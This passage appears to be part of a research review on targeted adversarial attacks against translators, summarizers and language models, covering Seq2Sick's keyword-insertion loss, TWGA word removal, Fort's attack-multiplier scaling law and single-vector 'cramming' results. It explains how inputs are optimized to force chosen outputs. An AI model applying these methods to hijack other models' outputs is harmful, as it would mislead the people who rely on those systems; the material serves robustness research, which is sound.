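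No published study seems to have retrained a translator with a different output vocabulary and measured how often targeted attacks succeed, but researchers have varied the vocabulary for other reasons. In the closest experiment, from *Towards Reasonably-Sized Character-Level Transformer NMT by Finetuning Subword Systems* (2020), Libovický and Fraser trained translators with 0 to 32,000 merges, then replaced a growing share of the source words with common misspellings. The table shows the estimated fraction of BLEU lost if the replacement rate rose to 100%. Some values exceed 1 because they come from a straight line fitted to the scores. The sentence lengths are for the English–German data.

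| Merges | Tokens per sentence | English to German | German to English | English to Czech | English to Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 28.4 | 1.07 | 0.45 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 8,000 | 36.2 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 61.4 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 126.1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Smaller vocabularies made translation models somewhat less sensitive to misspellings. Most of the improvement came with the final step to single characters, and it depended on the training method. When Libovický and Fraser converted an English-to-German model with 500 merges directly into a character model, its measured sensitivity barely changed, from 1.00 to 0.99. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) describes other evidence as mixed.

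These results are weak evidence for or against the 2018 claim that a large vocabulary protects against targeted attacks. The experiment used random misspellings and counted any loss of quality. It also changed the units on both sides of the translator, and the input side probably matters more here. A typo changes one token for a model that reads characters, but it can break a familiar subword into several unfamiliar pieces. In the table, noise harmed models with large vocabularies slightly more, which is the opposite of the effect claimed for targeted attacks.

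Changing the vocabulary can also change translation quality, which an experimenter would have to account for. Ding, Renduchintala and Duh (2019), in *A Call for Prudent Choice of Subword Merge Operations*, found that a poor choice of the number of merges can by itself lower a translation model's score by 3 to 4 BLEU points. *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level* (2021) reports that adjusting the vocabulary size of character-based models improves their translations of noisy user-written text. A model with a different vocabulary may therefore be easier or harder to attack simply because it translates worse or better.

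A smaller vocabulary also makes the target longer. "Guerre" might be a single token in a vocabulary of 32,000, but it is six tokens in a vocabulary of perhaps 100 characters. If all tokens were equally likely, specifying the word would take 40 bits instead of 15. In practice the last few letters are easy to predict from the first ones, so the real difference is smaller. Still, an attacker has to get every letter right, and shrinking a subword vocabulary very far also means the same word takes more output tokens.

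The most recent work on attacking translation systems has mostly aimed to lower translation quality rather than to produce a chosen output. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that they are harder to translate. The rewrites lowered average translation quality from 0.63 to 0.48 on COMET, a learned quality score, without adding grammatical errors. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes translation as classification with infinitely many labels, but it also measures success by the loss of quality, so any bad translation will do, however many labels there are. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) aims for a chosen meaning, but it alters sound instead of text and doesn't isolate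 the effect of vocabulary size.

Models better suited to a direct test now exist. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converts a language model with 27 billion parameters from subwords to bytes, cutting its vocabulary to 384 symbols. The conversion leaves the main body of the network's architecture unchanged, and the model keeps most of its original ability after further training. Attacking both versions with the same target words would compare two very different vocabularies in otherwise similar models, although the input units would differ as well as the output units.

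The type of translator used in the 2018 study would avoid that last problem because it reads characters regardless of which words it can output. One could train several copies with output vocabularies of, say, 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 whole words, replacing words outside each vocabulary with a common placeholder. The targets would be words that appear in every vocabulary and have similar probabilities across the copies before the attack. If attack success still fell as the vocabulary grew, vocabulary size would be a much more likely cause than it is in either existing experiment.

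## Translation and summarization experiments that vary how many words are required

Attacks succeed much less often when they must force more words into the output, even when the vocabulary stays the same. Seq2Sick, an attack that Cheng and colleagues released in 2018 and published in 2020, forced one randomly chosen word into almost every headline a summarizer wrote, but three words into fewer than half. Success rates also depend on whether invalid examples count, and Wu and colleagues measured the difference.

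### How Seq2Sick works

Seq2Sick is a white-box attack that replaces whole words of the source. It relies on a loss that falls as the keyword gets closer to ranking first somewhere in the output. If $z_{t,j}$ is the logit of word j at output position t, the loss for a keyword k is

$$L_k = \min_t \max\left(-\epsilon,\; \max_{j \ne k} z_{t,j} - z_{t,k}\right)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the gap between the keyword and its strongest rival at one position. The minimum selects the position with the smallest gap, as in the later attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues. Once the keyword leads by ε, a bigger lead does not reduce the loss further.

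With several keywords, the attack adds up their losses, and the keywords can then compete for the same position. Suppose an attacker wants both "police" and "arrest" in a headline, and the gaps are as follows:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for "police" | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Gap for "arrest" | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Both words are closest at position 2, but only one of them can go there. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a mask. When a keyword ranks first at some position, the loss for the remaining keywords ignores that position. If "police" takes position 2, the attack tries to put "arrest" in position 3, where the gap is 4 instead of 2. (The printed formula masks the position for every keyword, including the one already there, but the explanation in the text mentions only the remaining ones.)

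The attack also has to keep the source sentence similar to the original and made of real words. Let $x_i$ be the vector of the i-th source word, $\delta_i$ the change to it, and W the set of vectors that belong to real words. The full problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_k L_k + \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \lVert x_i + \delta_i - w \rVert \quad \text{with every } x_i + \delta_i \in W$$

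The second term, called a group lasso, adds up the lengths of the changes to limit how many words change. A more common penalty adds up the squared lengths, which favors many small changes over one large one. With squaring, moving one word by 2 units gives a penalty of 4, while moving two words by 1 unit each gives a penalty of only 2. Without squaring, both penalties are 2. Squaring suits images, where nobody notices small changes, but in text any change means a different word. The algorithm also shortens every change by a fixed amount at each step and cancels any shorter than that amount, so most words stay the same.

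The third term pulls each altered vector toward the nearest real word's vector, and the condition at the end requires it to match a real word's vector. Seq2Sick enforces this by replacing each altered vector with a real word's vector after every step of the search. Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which optimizes the vectors freely and rounds them to real words only at the end. This method failed on all 100 sequences they tried from Gigaword, a collection of news sentences and headlines. The vectors it finds can be far from any real word's vector, so rounding them can undo the attack.

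### From one keyword to three

The summarizer in these experiments condensed news sentences into headlines, and the translator turned short English image descriptions into German. Both were recurrent networks whose inputs and outputs were sequences of whole words. Cheng and colleagues drew keywords at random from the output vocabulary, leaving out words such as "a" and "the". DUC2003 and DUC2004 are two more sets of news sentences. The column for independent keywords shows what the success rate would be if each additional keyword were as easy to insert as the first.

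| Data | Keywords | Success | If independent | Words changed | Share of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 1 | 99.8% | | 2.04 | 7% |
| Gigaword | 2 | 96.5% | 99.6% | 4.96 | 16% |
| Gigaword | 3 | 43.0% | 99.4% | 8.86 | 29% |
| DUC2003 | 1 | 99.6% | | 2.25 | 6% |
| DUC2003 | 2 | 87.6% | 99.2% | 5.57 | 16% |
| DUC2003 | 3 | 38.3% | 98.8% | 9.35 | 26% |
| DUC2004 | 1 | 99.6% | | 2.21 | 6% |
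| DUC2004 | 2 | 87.8% | 99.2% | 5.1 | 14% |
| DUC2004 | 3 | 37.4% | 98.8% | 9.3 | 26% |
| Translation | 1 | 100.0% | | 1.8 | 16% |
| Translation | 2 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 4.0 | 35% |
| Translation | 3 | 69.6% | 100.0% | 5.3 | 46% |

The single-keyword results are further evidence against the 2018 claim about "most possible target words". The attack almost always got a randomly chosen word into the output, at least under a lenient rule that the word could appear anywhere.

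The drop in success rate from one keyword to three can't come from vocabulary size either, because the vocabulary was the same throughout. If the keywords were independent, about 99% of three-keyword attacks on Gigaword would succeed, but only 43% did. So the keywords must interfere with each other.

One likely reason is that the output has too little room. The original headlines in Cheng and colleagues' examples are only five to nine words long, so three keywords would take up a third or more of the headline. In the two-keyword example above, "arrest" ended up in its second-best position, and a third keyword would have even fewer positions available. The decoder also has to fit unrelated words into one sentence. "Police" and "arrest" often occur together, but three words drawn at random usually don't, and each one may make the others less likely. Three keywords might have succeeded more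 often in translation because translations are longer than headlines. The source descriptions averaged 11.5 words, and a German translation usually has about as many words as its source.

The edits could also interfere with each other, because each new source word affects the whole output and a change that adds one keyword may remove another. The second and third keywords also required more editing than the first on all three summarization datasets. On Gigaword, the first keyword took about two changed words, the second another three and the third another four. Cheng and colleagues used the same penalties on changes for all of these attacks, so an attack that needed more changes had a larger total penalty. They didn't repeat the experiment with weaker penalties or longer outputs, so we can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

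Results for the non-overlapping attack, which requires a different word at every position of the output, also suggest that how much of the output an attack must change matters. On Gigaword this attack succeeded 86.0% of the time, less often than the keyword attack with one keyword or even two. On translation it succeeded 89.4% of the time and changed 3.5 input words on average, about twice as many as the attack with one keyword. Cheng and colleagues describe the keyword attack as the more challenging of the two, but getting one particular word into the output was apparently easier than changing every word, even though any new words would do.

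The altered sentences also became much less natural. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word under a language model, so it is higher for stranger text. On DUC2003 it rose from 102 for the original sentences to 160 with one keyword and 352 with two. Cheng and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the attack preserved sentence structure, which seems too favorable a reading of the two-keyword result. To check whether meaning was preserved, they ran a sentiment classifier on 500 sentences, and only 2.2% changed sentiment when altered. This is weak evidence, because a sentence can describe a completely different event and still be negative in tone.

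### Are text generators more robust than image classifiers?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. But the two kinds of model differ in their inputs as well as their outputs, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the large output space accounts for any of the difference in robustness.

Cheng and colleagues' results for a single keyword suggest that the inputs explain much of the difference between attacks on text and image models. Success rates of nearly 100% are about as high as those of strong attacks on image classifiers. The text attacks differ in that people can see the changes, which would be true however many outputs the model had. Cheng and colleagues also argue that it's harder to turn a whole output into one particular sentence, and that some sentences may be impossible to produce. This is plausible and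 consistent with the results for three keywords, but the paper includes no exact-match experiment.

Text classifiers are a better comparison because they have discrete inputs but few outputs. *TextBugger* (2018) reports attacks on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Two of the attacks changed the word vectors first and then rounded them to real words, like the method that failed on all 100 Gigaword sequences. These two attacks succeeded in only 24% to 41% of cases, even with only two classes. Rounding at the end is therefore a poor method for text in general, and its failure on the summarizer is weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary size.

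The main attack in *TextBugger*, which misspells influential words or replaces them with similar ones, succeeded in 80% to 95% of cases. On the shorter reviews, which average 32 words, it changed between 6% and 10% of the words. Seq2Sick forced a random keyword into 99.8% of headlines by changing about 7% of the words in sentences of similar length. These results suggest that a large output space does not make text generators much harder to attack than two-class models. The comparison is rough, though, because the attack on reviews had to keep the text similar in meaning, while Seq2Sick could change the meaning completely.

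The type of model also matters. When Cheng and colleagues attacked a subword Transformer, the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower. They attribute this to the Transformer's design, but the switch to subwords also changed the vocabulary and the units the attacker could replace. Seq2Sick was also less effective on the Transformers that Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked.

### Keywords that come from the source

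Some of Seq2Sick's successes look less impressive when one reads the altered sentences. With "police" and "arrest" as keywords, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the headline then began "north police arrest fourth winter". Cheng and colleagues say that the attack doesn't simply write the keywords into the source, and neither word appears there. But detectives are police, and "apprehended" means arrested, so the headline was more or less an accurate summary of the altered sentence.

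In other examples, the altered input explains only part of the changed output. In a sentence about Boris Yeltsin staying at home with a respiratory infection, the attack replaced two words with "cops cops", and the new headline was "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". The altered source mentioned police, but nothing in it suggested an arrest, so the arrest was a real error. In a translation example with "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits) as keywords, the attack put "dog" into a sentence about two men jumping into the air on a beach. The German output included a dog sitting in the air, although the attack had not inserted anything about sitting.

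Cheng and colleagues counted all of these as successes, whether or not the altered source justified the new output.

Wu and colleagues measured how often the keyword correctly translates a word in the altered sentence. They ran Seq2Sick on 1,418 English sentences and a Transformer that translates them into Chinese. For each Chinese keyword, they use a bilingual dictionary to find the English words it can translate. If one of these words appears in the altered sentence and none appeared in the original, they count the example as invalid. In one of their illustrations, the keyword is a Chinese word for "sleep", and the altered English sentence contains "sleeping".

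In this test, as noted earlier, 44% of Seq2Sick's successes were invalid, which left valid successes for about 33% of the sentences.

The dictionary test can undercount or overcount invalid examples. It undercounts them when it misses words closely related to the keyword. With a similar list of equivalents for the North Korea headline, "apprehended" would probably count as an equivalent of "arrest", but "detectives" might not appear under "police". The test can also overcount, because an English equivalent might appear in the altered sentence in a sense that doesn't justify the Chinese keyword, and then the model did make an error.

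The 33% figure may also underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Seq2Sick's loss does not discourage the use of equivalents of the keyword. An attack that avoided equivalents from the start might find a valid example for some sentences where Seq2Sick stopped at an invalid one.

### Checking a translation by translating it back

Another way to detect invalid examples is to translate the output back into the source language. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, show why the original reference translation is no longer a fair standard once the source has changed. In one Chinese sentence, they replaced "high and new technologies" with a word that means "high-level leadership". The model translated the new sentence correctly, but its BLEU score against the original reference fell from 39 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 100. A translation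 can also be wrong because it hasn't changed. When they changed "win" to "lost" in an English sentence about Biden and the election, Google Translate still gave the Chinese translation in which he won.

Zhang and colleagues translate the altered sentence into the target language and back, then measure how closely the result matches the altered sentence. If the match is much worse than it is for the original sentence, they count the attack as successful. This should exclude many of Seq2Sick's invalid examples without a dictionary, because if the attacker writes "dog" and the German translation contains "Hund", translating it back will probably produce "dog" again.

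A poor round-trip result can also come from the model that translates back. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second check for this. It takes the translation of the altered sentence, translates it into the source language and then back again. If the result stays close to the starting translation, the return model is probably reliable on that sentence, and any loss in the first round trip must come from the model under attack. In the English-to-French experiment, this check removed about 10% of the examples that had passed the single round trip. It can also discard real errors, because the model under attack does the last step of the second trip and may fail there.

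Both methods measure the quality of the whole sentence. They would be less suitable for keyword attacks that change only one word, since a single wrong word in a long translation might barely affect the score.

### Inserting a word and removing one

Wu and colleagues also ran attacks meant to remove a given word from the translation. An example is invalid if the attack removed the corresponding word from the source. The last column of the table multiplies the success rate by the share of valid examples. WTextFooler is a word-substitution attack that uses gradients to choose which source words to replace. Targeted Flips is an earlier attack that Wu and colleagues used for removal.

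| Attack | Goal | Success | Invalid share of successes | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | insert | 0% | | 0% |
| WTextFooler | insert | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Seq2Sick | insert | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| Random replacement | remove | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
| WTextFooler | remove | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Targeted Flips | remove | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

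Random replacement replaces 30% of the source tokens, so it has at least a 30% chance of replacing the word in question. This explains most of its removals, since invalid removals occurred in about 35% of all sentences, close to what we would expect from that chance alone.

The complete failure to insert a word isn't surprising either. In a sentence of 36 tokens, roughly the average for this test set, the method replaces about 11. If it draws the new tokens evenly from the English vocabulary of about 48,000, the chance that a particular token is among them is about 1 in 4,400. Wu and colleagues averaged over three runs, for a total of 4,254 attempts. Even if the translator had translated every random token correctly, we would expect only about one success for a keyword with a single English equivalent, and perhaps a few for a keyword with several.

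In this kind of blind search, doubling the vocabulary size halves the chance of drawing the right word. Seq2Sick avoids this limit by using gradients to find source words that raise the keyword's score. Its share of valid insertions was almost the same as WTextFooler's share of valid removals. For the weaker attacks, inserting a chosen word was far harder than removing one, but the difference largely disappears when we compare the best attack for each goal.

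### A stricter test of removal

To rule out invalid examples in advance, Wu and colleagues then required the attacker to leave a chosen source word unchanged and keep all its dictionary translations out of the output. They designed a new attack for this task, Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack (TWGA).

TWGA keeps a table of scores for every vocabulary word at every position of the source sentence. It turns these scores into probabilities, adding random noise so that repeated draws give different sentences, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, penalize sentences that don't sound natural. The part of the loss that makes translations disappear is

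$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_t \sum_{h \in Z} \max\left(z_{t,h} - \max_{j \notin Z} z_{t,j} + \mu,\; 0\right)$$

where Z contains the tokens of the word's dictionary translations and μ is the margin by which they have to lose. This is almost the mirror image of Seq2Sick's loss. To insert a keyword, an attacker needs one position where it beats every other word. To remove a word, the attacker needs some other word to beat it at every position. As in the geometry of the output layer, extra words add rivals, which makes insertion harder and removal easier.

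Wu and colleagues tested the attacks on two translation models, an older recurrent network (LSTM) and the Transformer. For Seq2Sick, they reversed the loss so that the attack would remove words instead of inserting them. The last column shows the average number of edits divided by sentence length.

| Attack | Success, LSTM | Success, Transformer | Edits, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.85% | 10.60% | 32% |
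| WTextFooler | 45.05% | 32.79% | 8% |
| Targeted Flips | 33.85% | 34.47% | 7% |
| Seq2Sick, reversed | 57.68% | 47.19% | 15% |
| TWGA | 82.82% | 72.91% | 12% |

Random replacement and WTextFooler succeeded much less often on the Transformer than they had under the looser rule. TWGA's success rates of 82.82% and 72.91% show that translation models make many real errors on words the attacker hasn't touched. These rates measure removal, not how often an attacker could force a chosen word into the translation.

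Four of the five attacks were less successful on the Transformer than on the LSTM, by 4 to 12 percentage points. Vocabulary size can't explain the difference, because the two translators have the same vocabularies. The Transformer also translates better, with a BLEU score of 39 compared with 27 for the LSTM. Either its design or its better translations might make it more robust.

TWGA's success rate also depends on the text. On a much larger set of nearly 54,000 test cases from web pages, its success rate against the same Transformer fell to 57.87%, while the reversed Seq2Sick's rate fell to 42.44%.

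Even under the stricter rule, some successes are questionable. The translator may have used a correct translation that the dictionary doesn't list, and not all the altered sentences made sense. Human raters judged 100 sentences that all the attacks had altered successfully. They rated 6% of TWGA's versions as meaningless, 60% as mediocre and 34% as meaningful, compared with 16%, 63% and 21% for Seq2Sick.

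A similar rule for insertion would bar the attacker from adding any dictionary equivalent of the keyword to the source. Researchers could then repeat the tests with one, two and three keywords and measure how much of the decline that Cheng and colleagues found remains when only real errors count as successes.

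## Language model experiments on the input control each output token costs

In the summarization experiments, each extra keyword made an attack harder, but the keywords also competed for room in a short headline, so it is difficult to tell how much harder one more word makes an attack by itself. Fort measured this more directly by prescribing every token of a language model's output, then varying the length of the output and the amount of input the attacker could change. In his main experiments, the attacker changes numbers inside the model instead of words, and so doesn't need to find real words with the right effect.

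### Counting bits on both sides

Fort treats a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens as a classifier whose classes are the V^t possible continuations of length t. An experimenter can therefore make the number of classes as large as desired by asking for a longer continuation.

The attacker's share of the input is adjustable too. A language model first replaces each token of its input with a vector of d numbers. In Fort's attack, the attacker adds a perturbation P to the vectors of the first a tokens, and the rest of the model runs as usual. Fort's hypothesis is that the longest continuation the attacker can prescribe, t_max, grows in proportion to a:

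$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

Here κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens the attacker controls for each input vector.

Fort derives a formula for κ by counting bits. If the model stores each number with p bits of precision, an attacker who controls one vector sets dp bits. Specifying one output token takes log₂ V bits, so specifying κ tokens takes κ log₂ V. Now suppose that the attacker has to control χ bits of input for every bit of output. Then

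$$\chi\, \kappa \log_2 V = dp, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. If χ were 1, every bit of input would give the attacker a full bit of output.

For Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters, d is 512, p is 16 and V is 50,304. One vector therefore holds 8,192 bits, and one output token takes 15.6. Fort measured a κ of 24.2, which gives

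$$\chi = \frac{512 \times 16}{24.2 \times 15.6} \approx 21.7$$

In other words, forcing one token took about 340 bits of input, or 21 of the 512 numbers in a vector.

The theory doesn't predict χ. Fort assumes it is roughly the same for all models, and the formula is useful for prediction only if he is right. In that case, κ should double when the vectors are twice as long, and it should fall slowly as the vocabulary grows.

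### How many tokens the attacks controlled

Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each attempt, he drew both the context and the target tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, and an optimizer then adjusted P for 300 steps to make the target more probable. The conference version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), defines success as the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly. This share is high for short targets and falls as they get longer. Fort fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and took t_max to be the length at which the share is 50%.

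Random targets are a hard test because they are the typical words that Ebrahimi and colleagues expected to be difficult to force, and because a string of them is gibberish that a language model would almost never write unprompted.

With control over one vector of Pythia-1.4B, t_max was 124 tokens, rising to 262 with two vectors, 511 with four and 910 with eight. Fort also weakened the attack by requiring one perturbation to work on several contexts at once, each with its own target, as in his multi-attacks on images. With eight contexts sharing one vector, t_max fell to 17 tokens per context. Across this range, t_max was close to proportional to the number of vectors per context, at between 114 and 141 tokens per vector. Pythia-2.8B fits this pattern less well, with 183 tokens per vector for the weakest attack and 104 for the strongest.

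| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort finds it surprising that χ stays between about 15 and 25 for the Pythia models, whose parameter counts differ by a factor of 40. Microsoft's Phi-1 is an outlier at 49. Its vectors are as long as Pythia-1.4B's and its vocabulary is almost the same size, yet an attacker controls only a third as many of its output tokens. No other term in the formula could explain this difference, so it appears as a higher χ. Longer vectors don't always help the attacker, since κ is lower for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-1.4B,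 which has shorter vectors.

Some of the values are also uncertain. The paper gives κ for Pythia-1.4B as both 119 and 128.4. The lower figure comes from varying the number of vectors and contexts, and the higher one also includes attacks that could change only a fraction of the numbers in a vector. For Pythia-160M, the summary table gives 36.2, but the corresponding plot shows 31.2. These discrepancies are small compared with the differences between models.

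Fort describes κ as the number of tokens an attacker can determine exactly, but at t_max only half of the target tokens are correct on average. An attacker who needs every token to be correct has to target a shorter text.

The attack still works when other tokens separate it from the text it controls. On Pythia-70M, Fort put random tokens between the attacked vectors and the continuation. Adding up to about 100 made no visible difference. With 2,000 in between, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens, a third of the number it controlled with none.

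### Replacing tokens instead of changing vectors

Most language model users can only type text, so Fort also tested an attack that replaces whole tokens, using Pythia-70M and contexts of 40 random tokens. The search starts with the first token of the context, tries every vocabulary token in its place, keeps the one that makes the target most probable, and moves to the next position. At the 50% level, forcing one output token took 11.7 replaced tokens, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4.

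Fort summarizes these results as an attack multiplier of about 0.12, or roughly eight input tokens for each output token. Choosing a token gives the attacker only log₂ V, or 15.6, bits, while choosing a vector gives 8,192, so his theory predicts that the multiplier for tokens will be about 0.002 times the multiplier for vectors. The measured ratio was 0.12/24.2, or about 0.005. The prediction is within a factor of three, which is fairly good given that the attacker controls over 500 times as many bits per position when choosing vectors.

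The match may be slightly better than Fort reports. His average of 0.12 seems to give the most weight to the least precise of the three measurements. The usual weighting, which favors the most precise one, gives about 0.09 and a ratio of 0.004.

By this count, χ is 8.3 for token replacement and 21.7 for changes to vectors, so each input bit controls more output in token replacement. Fort attributes the difference to training, in which the model saw real tokens but never arbitrary vectors. He also suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of precision. If Pythia-70M effectively used about six bits per number, χ would be the same for both attacks.

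The figure of 11.7 tokens probably overestimates how many an attacker needs, because the search never revises an earlier choice. By a counting argument, replacing one token could be enough, since there are as many possible replacements as possible targets. But nothing guarantees that each target has a replacement that produces it.

### Vocabulary size enters as a logarithm

Fort's formula gives a specific answer to the question from the 2018 claim. The table below applies it to Pythia-70M with χ fixed at 21.7, varying only the number of options at each step.

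| Options per choice | Bits per choice | Vector entries needed to force one choice | Choices that one vector controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 38 |
| 50,304 | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24 |
| 256,000 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 21 |

Forcing one token out of 50,304 should take about five times as much control over the input as forcing one class out of ten. The direction of this effect agrees with Ebrahimi and colleagues, but the control needed grows far more slowly than the number of tokens. Increasing the vocabulary from 50,304 tokens to 256,000 should shorten the controllable output by only 13%. Output length has a much larger effect, because an output twice as long needs twice as many attacked vectors.

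Even the 13% may be an overestimate in practice. Larger vocabularies contain longer tokens, so 21 tokens from the larger vocabulary could easily hold as much text as 24 from the smaller one.

When the attacker replaces tokens, vocabulary size cancels out of the formula. Each replaced token gives the attacker log₂ V bits and each output token requires χ log₂ V bits, so the multiplier is 1/χ for any V. A larger vocabulary increases the number of bits needed to specify each output token, but it also gives the attacker more options for each replacement. This applies only if the model uses the same vocabulary for input and output. The translation models in the 2018 study took characters as input and produced words, so a larger output vocabulary would not have given the attacker more options for each replacement.

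These are all predictions. The vocabularies of Fort's eight models range from 50,120 to 50,304 tokens, and the formula implies that this difference should change κ by about 0.03%, which is far too little to measure. For these models, log₂ V (15.6) also nearly cancels against the precision (16), so χ is almost equal to d/κ, the number of vector entries per output token. The results would fit just as well if vocabulary size had no effect, or a much larger one than the formula assumes. Fort's experiments support the claim that controllable length grows in proportion to the number of attacked vectors, but they don't test the formula's logarithmic dependence on vocabulary size.

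Comparing existing models with different vocabularies wouldn't be precise enough to test the predicted effect either, because the threefold gap between Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B is much larger than that effect.

### Likely tokens cost less

The formula assumes that every output token requires the same amount of input control, but some tokens are much easier to force than others. After "the United States of", a model will write "America" with hardly any control. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, studied a closely related problem and concluded that the amount of control required depends on surprisal, the number of bits needed to specify a token to the model, rather than on the number of tokens.

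"Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again" tests how much text a single input vector can hold. The researchers placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, left the model unchanged, and optimized the vector for up to 5,000 steps so that the model would predict the text. This is essentially Fort's attack with one vector and no other context, though the paper presents it as a study of compression. Its theoretical limit on the number of tokens, dp/log₂ V, is Fort's formula with χ set to 1.

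A text counted as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly. Kuratov and colleagues tried passages from books and strings of random words, which a model can't anticipate. They also measured how many bits of surprisal the vector removed from each text on average. The first five models in the table have vectors of 2,048 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens stored, books | Tokens stored, random words | Bits removed, books | Bits removed, random words |
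|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 32,000 | 512 | 382 | 1,835 | 1,893 |
| OPT-1.3B | 50,272 | 128 | 116 | 713 | 1,068 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50,304 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| OLMo-1B | 50,304 | 384 | 249 | 1,901 | 1,852 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 128,256 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

A single vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. Measured by how many bits of the model's uncertainty about the text the vector removed, the two results differ by just 7%. The vector appears to have a fixed capacity in bits, so it can encode more tokens when the text is predictable. When a text exceeded that capacity, the vector still removed about the same number of bits, but the model got some tokens wrong.

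If C is the budget and $y_1, \dots, y_t$ are the tokens of the target text, the condition for success is roughly

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \le C$$

where each p is the probability the model gives the token without the attacker's vector. By the rules of probability, this sum is also the surprisal of the text as a whole, however it is divided into tokens. A phrase with a probability of one in a million costs about 20 bits whether it is a single token or five tokens of four bits each.

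On this account, vocabulary size matters only when the attacker's targets get less likely as it grows, as randomly drawn targets do. Adding very unlikely words would barely change the input control needed to force a given word, as in the earlier example with "nurse". For random targets, the average surprisal is at least log₂ V, and it is higher unless the model assigns all tokens equal probability. Fort's formula can be seen as the special case of random targets, and an attacker who wants a plausible sentence should be able to control a much longer output than one who wants random tokens.

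The evidence that the vector removes a fixed number of bits, whatever the text, is weaker for older models. In Pythia and OPT, it removed 26% to 50% more bits from random words than from books. The number of extra tokens that the model got right was much closer, at 158 for books and 144 for random words in Pythia-1.4B. Assuming that each output token takes a fixed amount of input control describes these models about as well as assuming that each bit does. Most of Fort's results come from the Pythia family.

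Among the five models with vectors of the same length, those with the smallest and largest vocabularies both stored 512 tokens of book text. The three with vocabularies of about 50,300 tokens stored from 128 to 384. This isn't a controlled comparison, but how a model was built and trained evidently matters much more than its vocabulary size. Kuratov and colleagues warn against comparing bit counts across models with different vocabularies, so token counts are safer here.

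Their results agree with Fort's finding that the number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors, compared with the 8,192 that exact proportionality would give.

### Exact text and the limits of the search

Fort and Kuratov and colleagues both check each target token assuming that the earlier ones are correct. A model generating text by itself has to continue from its own mistakes. In one set of runs in *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.7% of 1,568 tokens correctly when it saw the correct preceding text, but only 1.3% when it generated the text with greedy decoding. The few errors it made with the correct preceding text were concentrated in the first two tokens, and during generation one wrong token at the start usually made the rest diverge from the target.

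Tarasov and colleagues therefore build up the target one token at a time. They optimize the vector until the model reproduces the first token, then the first two, and so on, stopping when the search can no longer find a vector that reproduces every token. This guarantees an exact match under greedy decoding. In their main experiment, one vector made Llama-3.1-8B output an average of 1,438 tokens of book text without error, so the earlier result mostly holds under the stricter rule.

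During the search, long runs of output tokens that needed little input control were interrupted by occasional tokens that needed much more, as one would expect if some tokens carry far more surprisal than others. Surprisal was the best indicator Tarasov and colleagues found, but they consider it too coarse to predict exactly where a model will fail.

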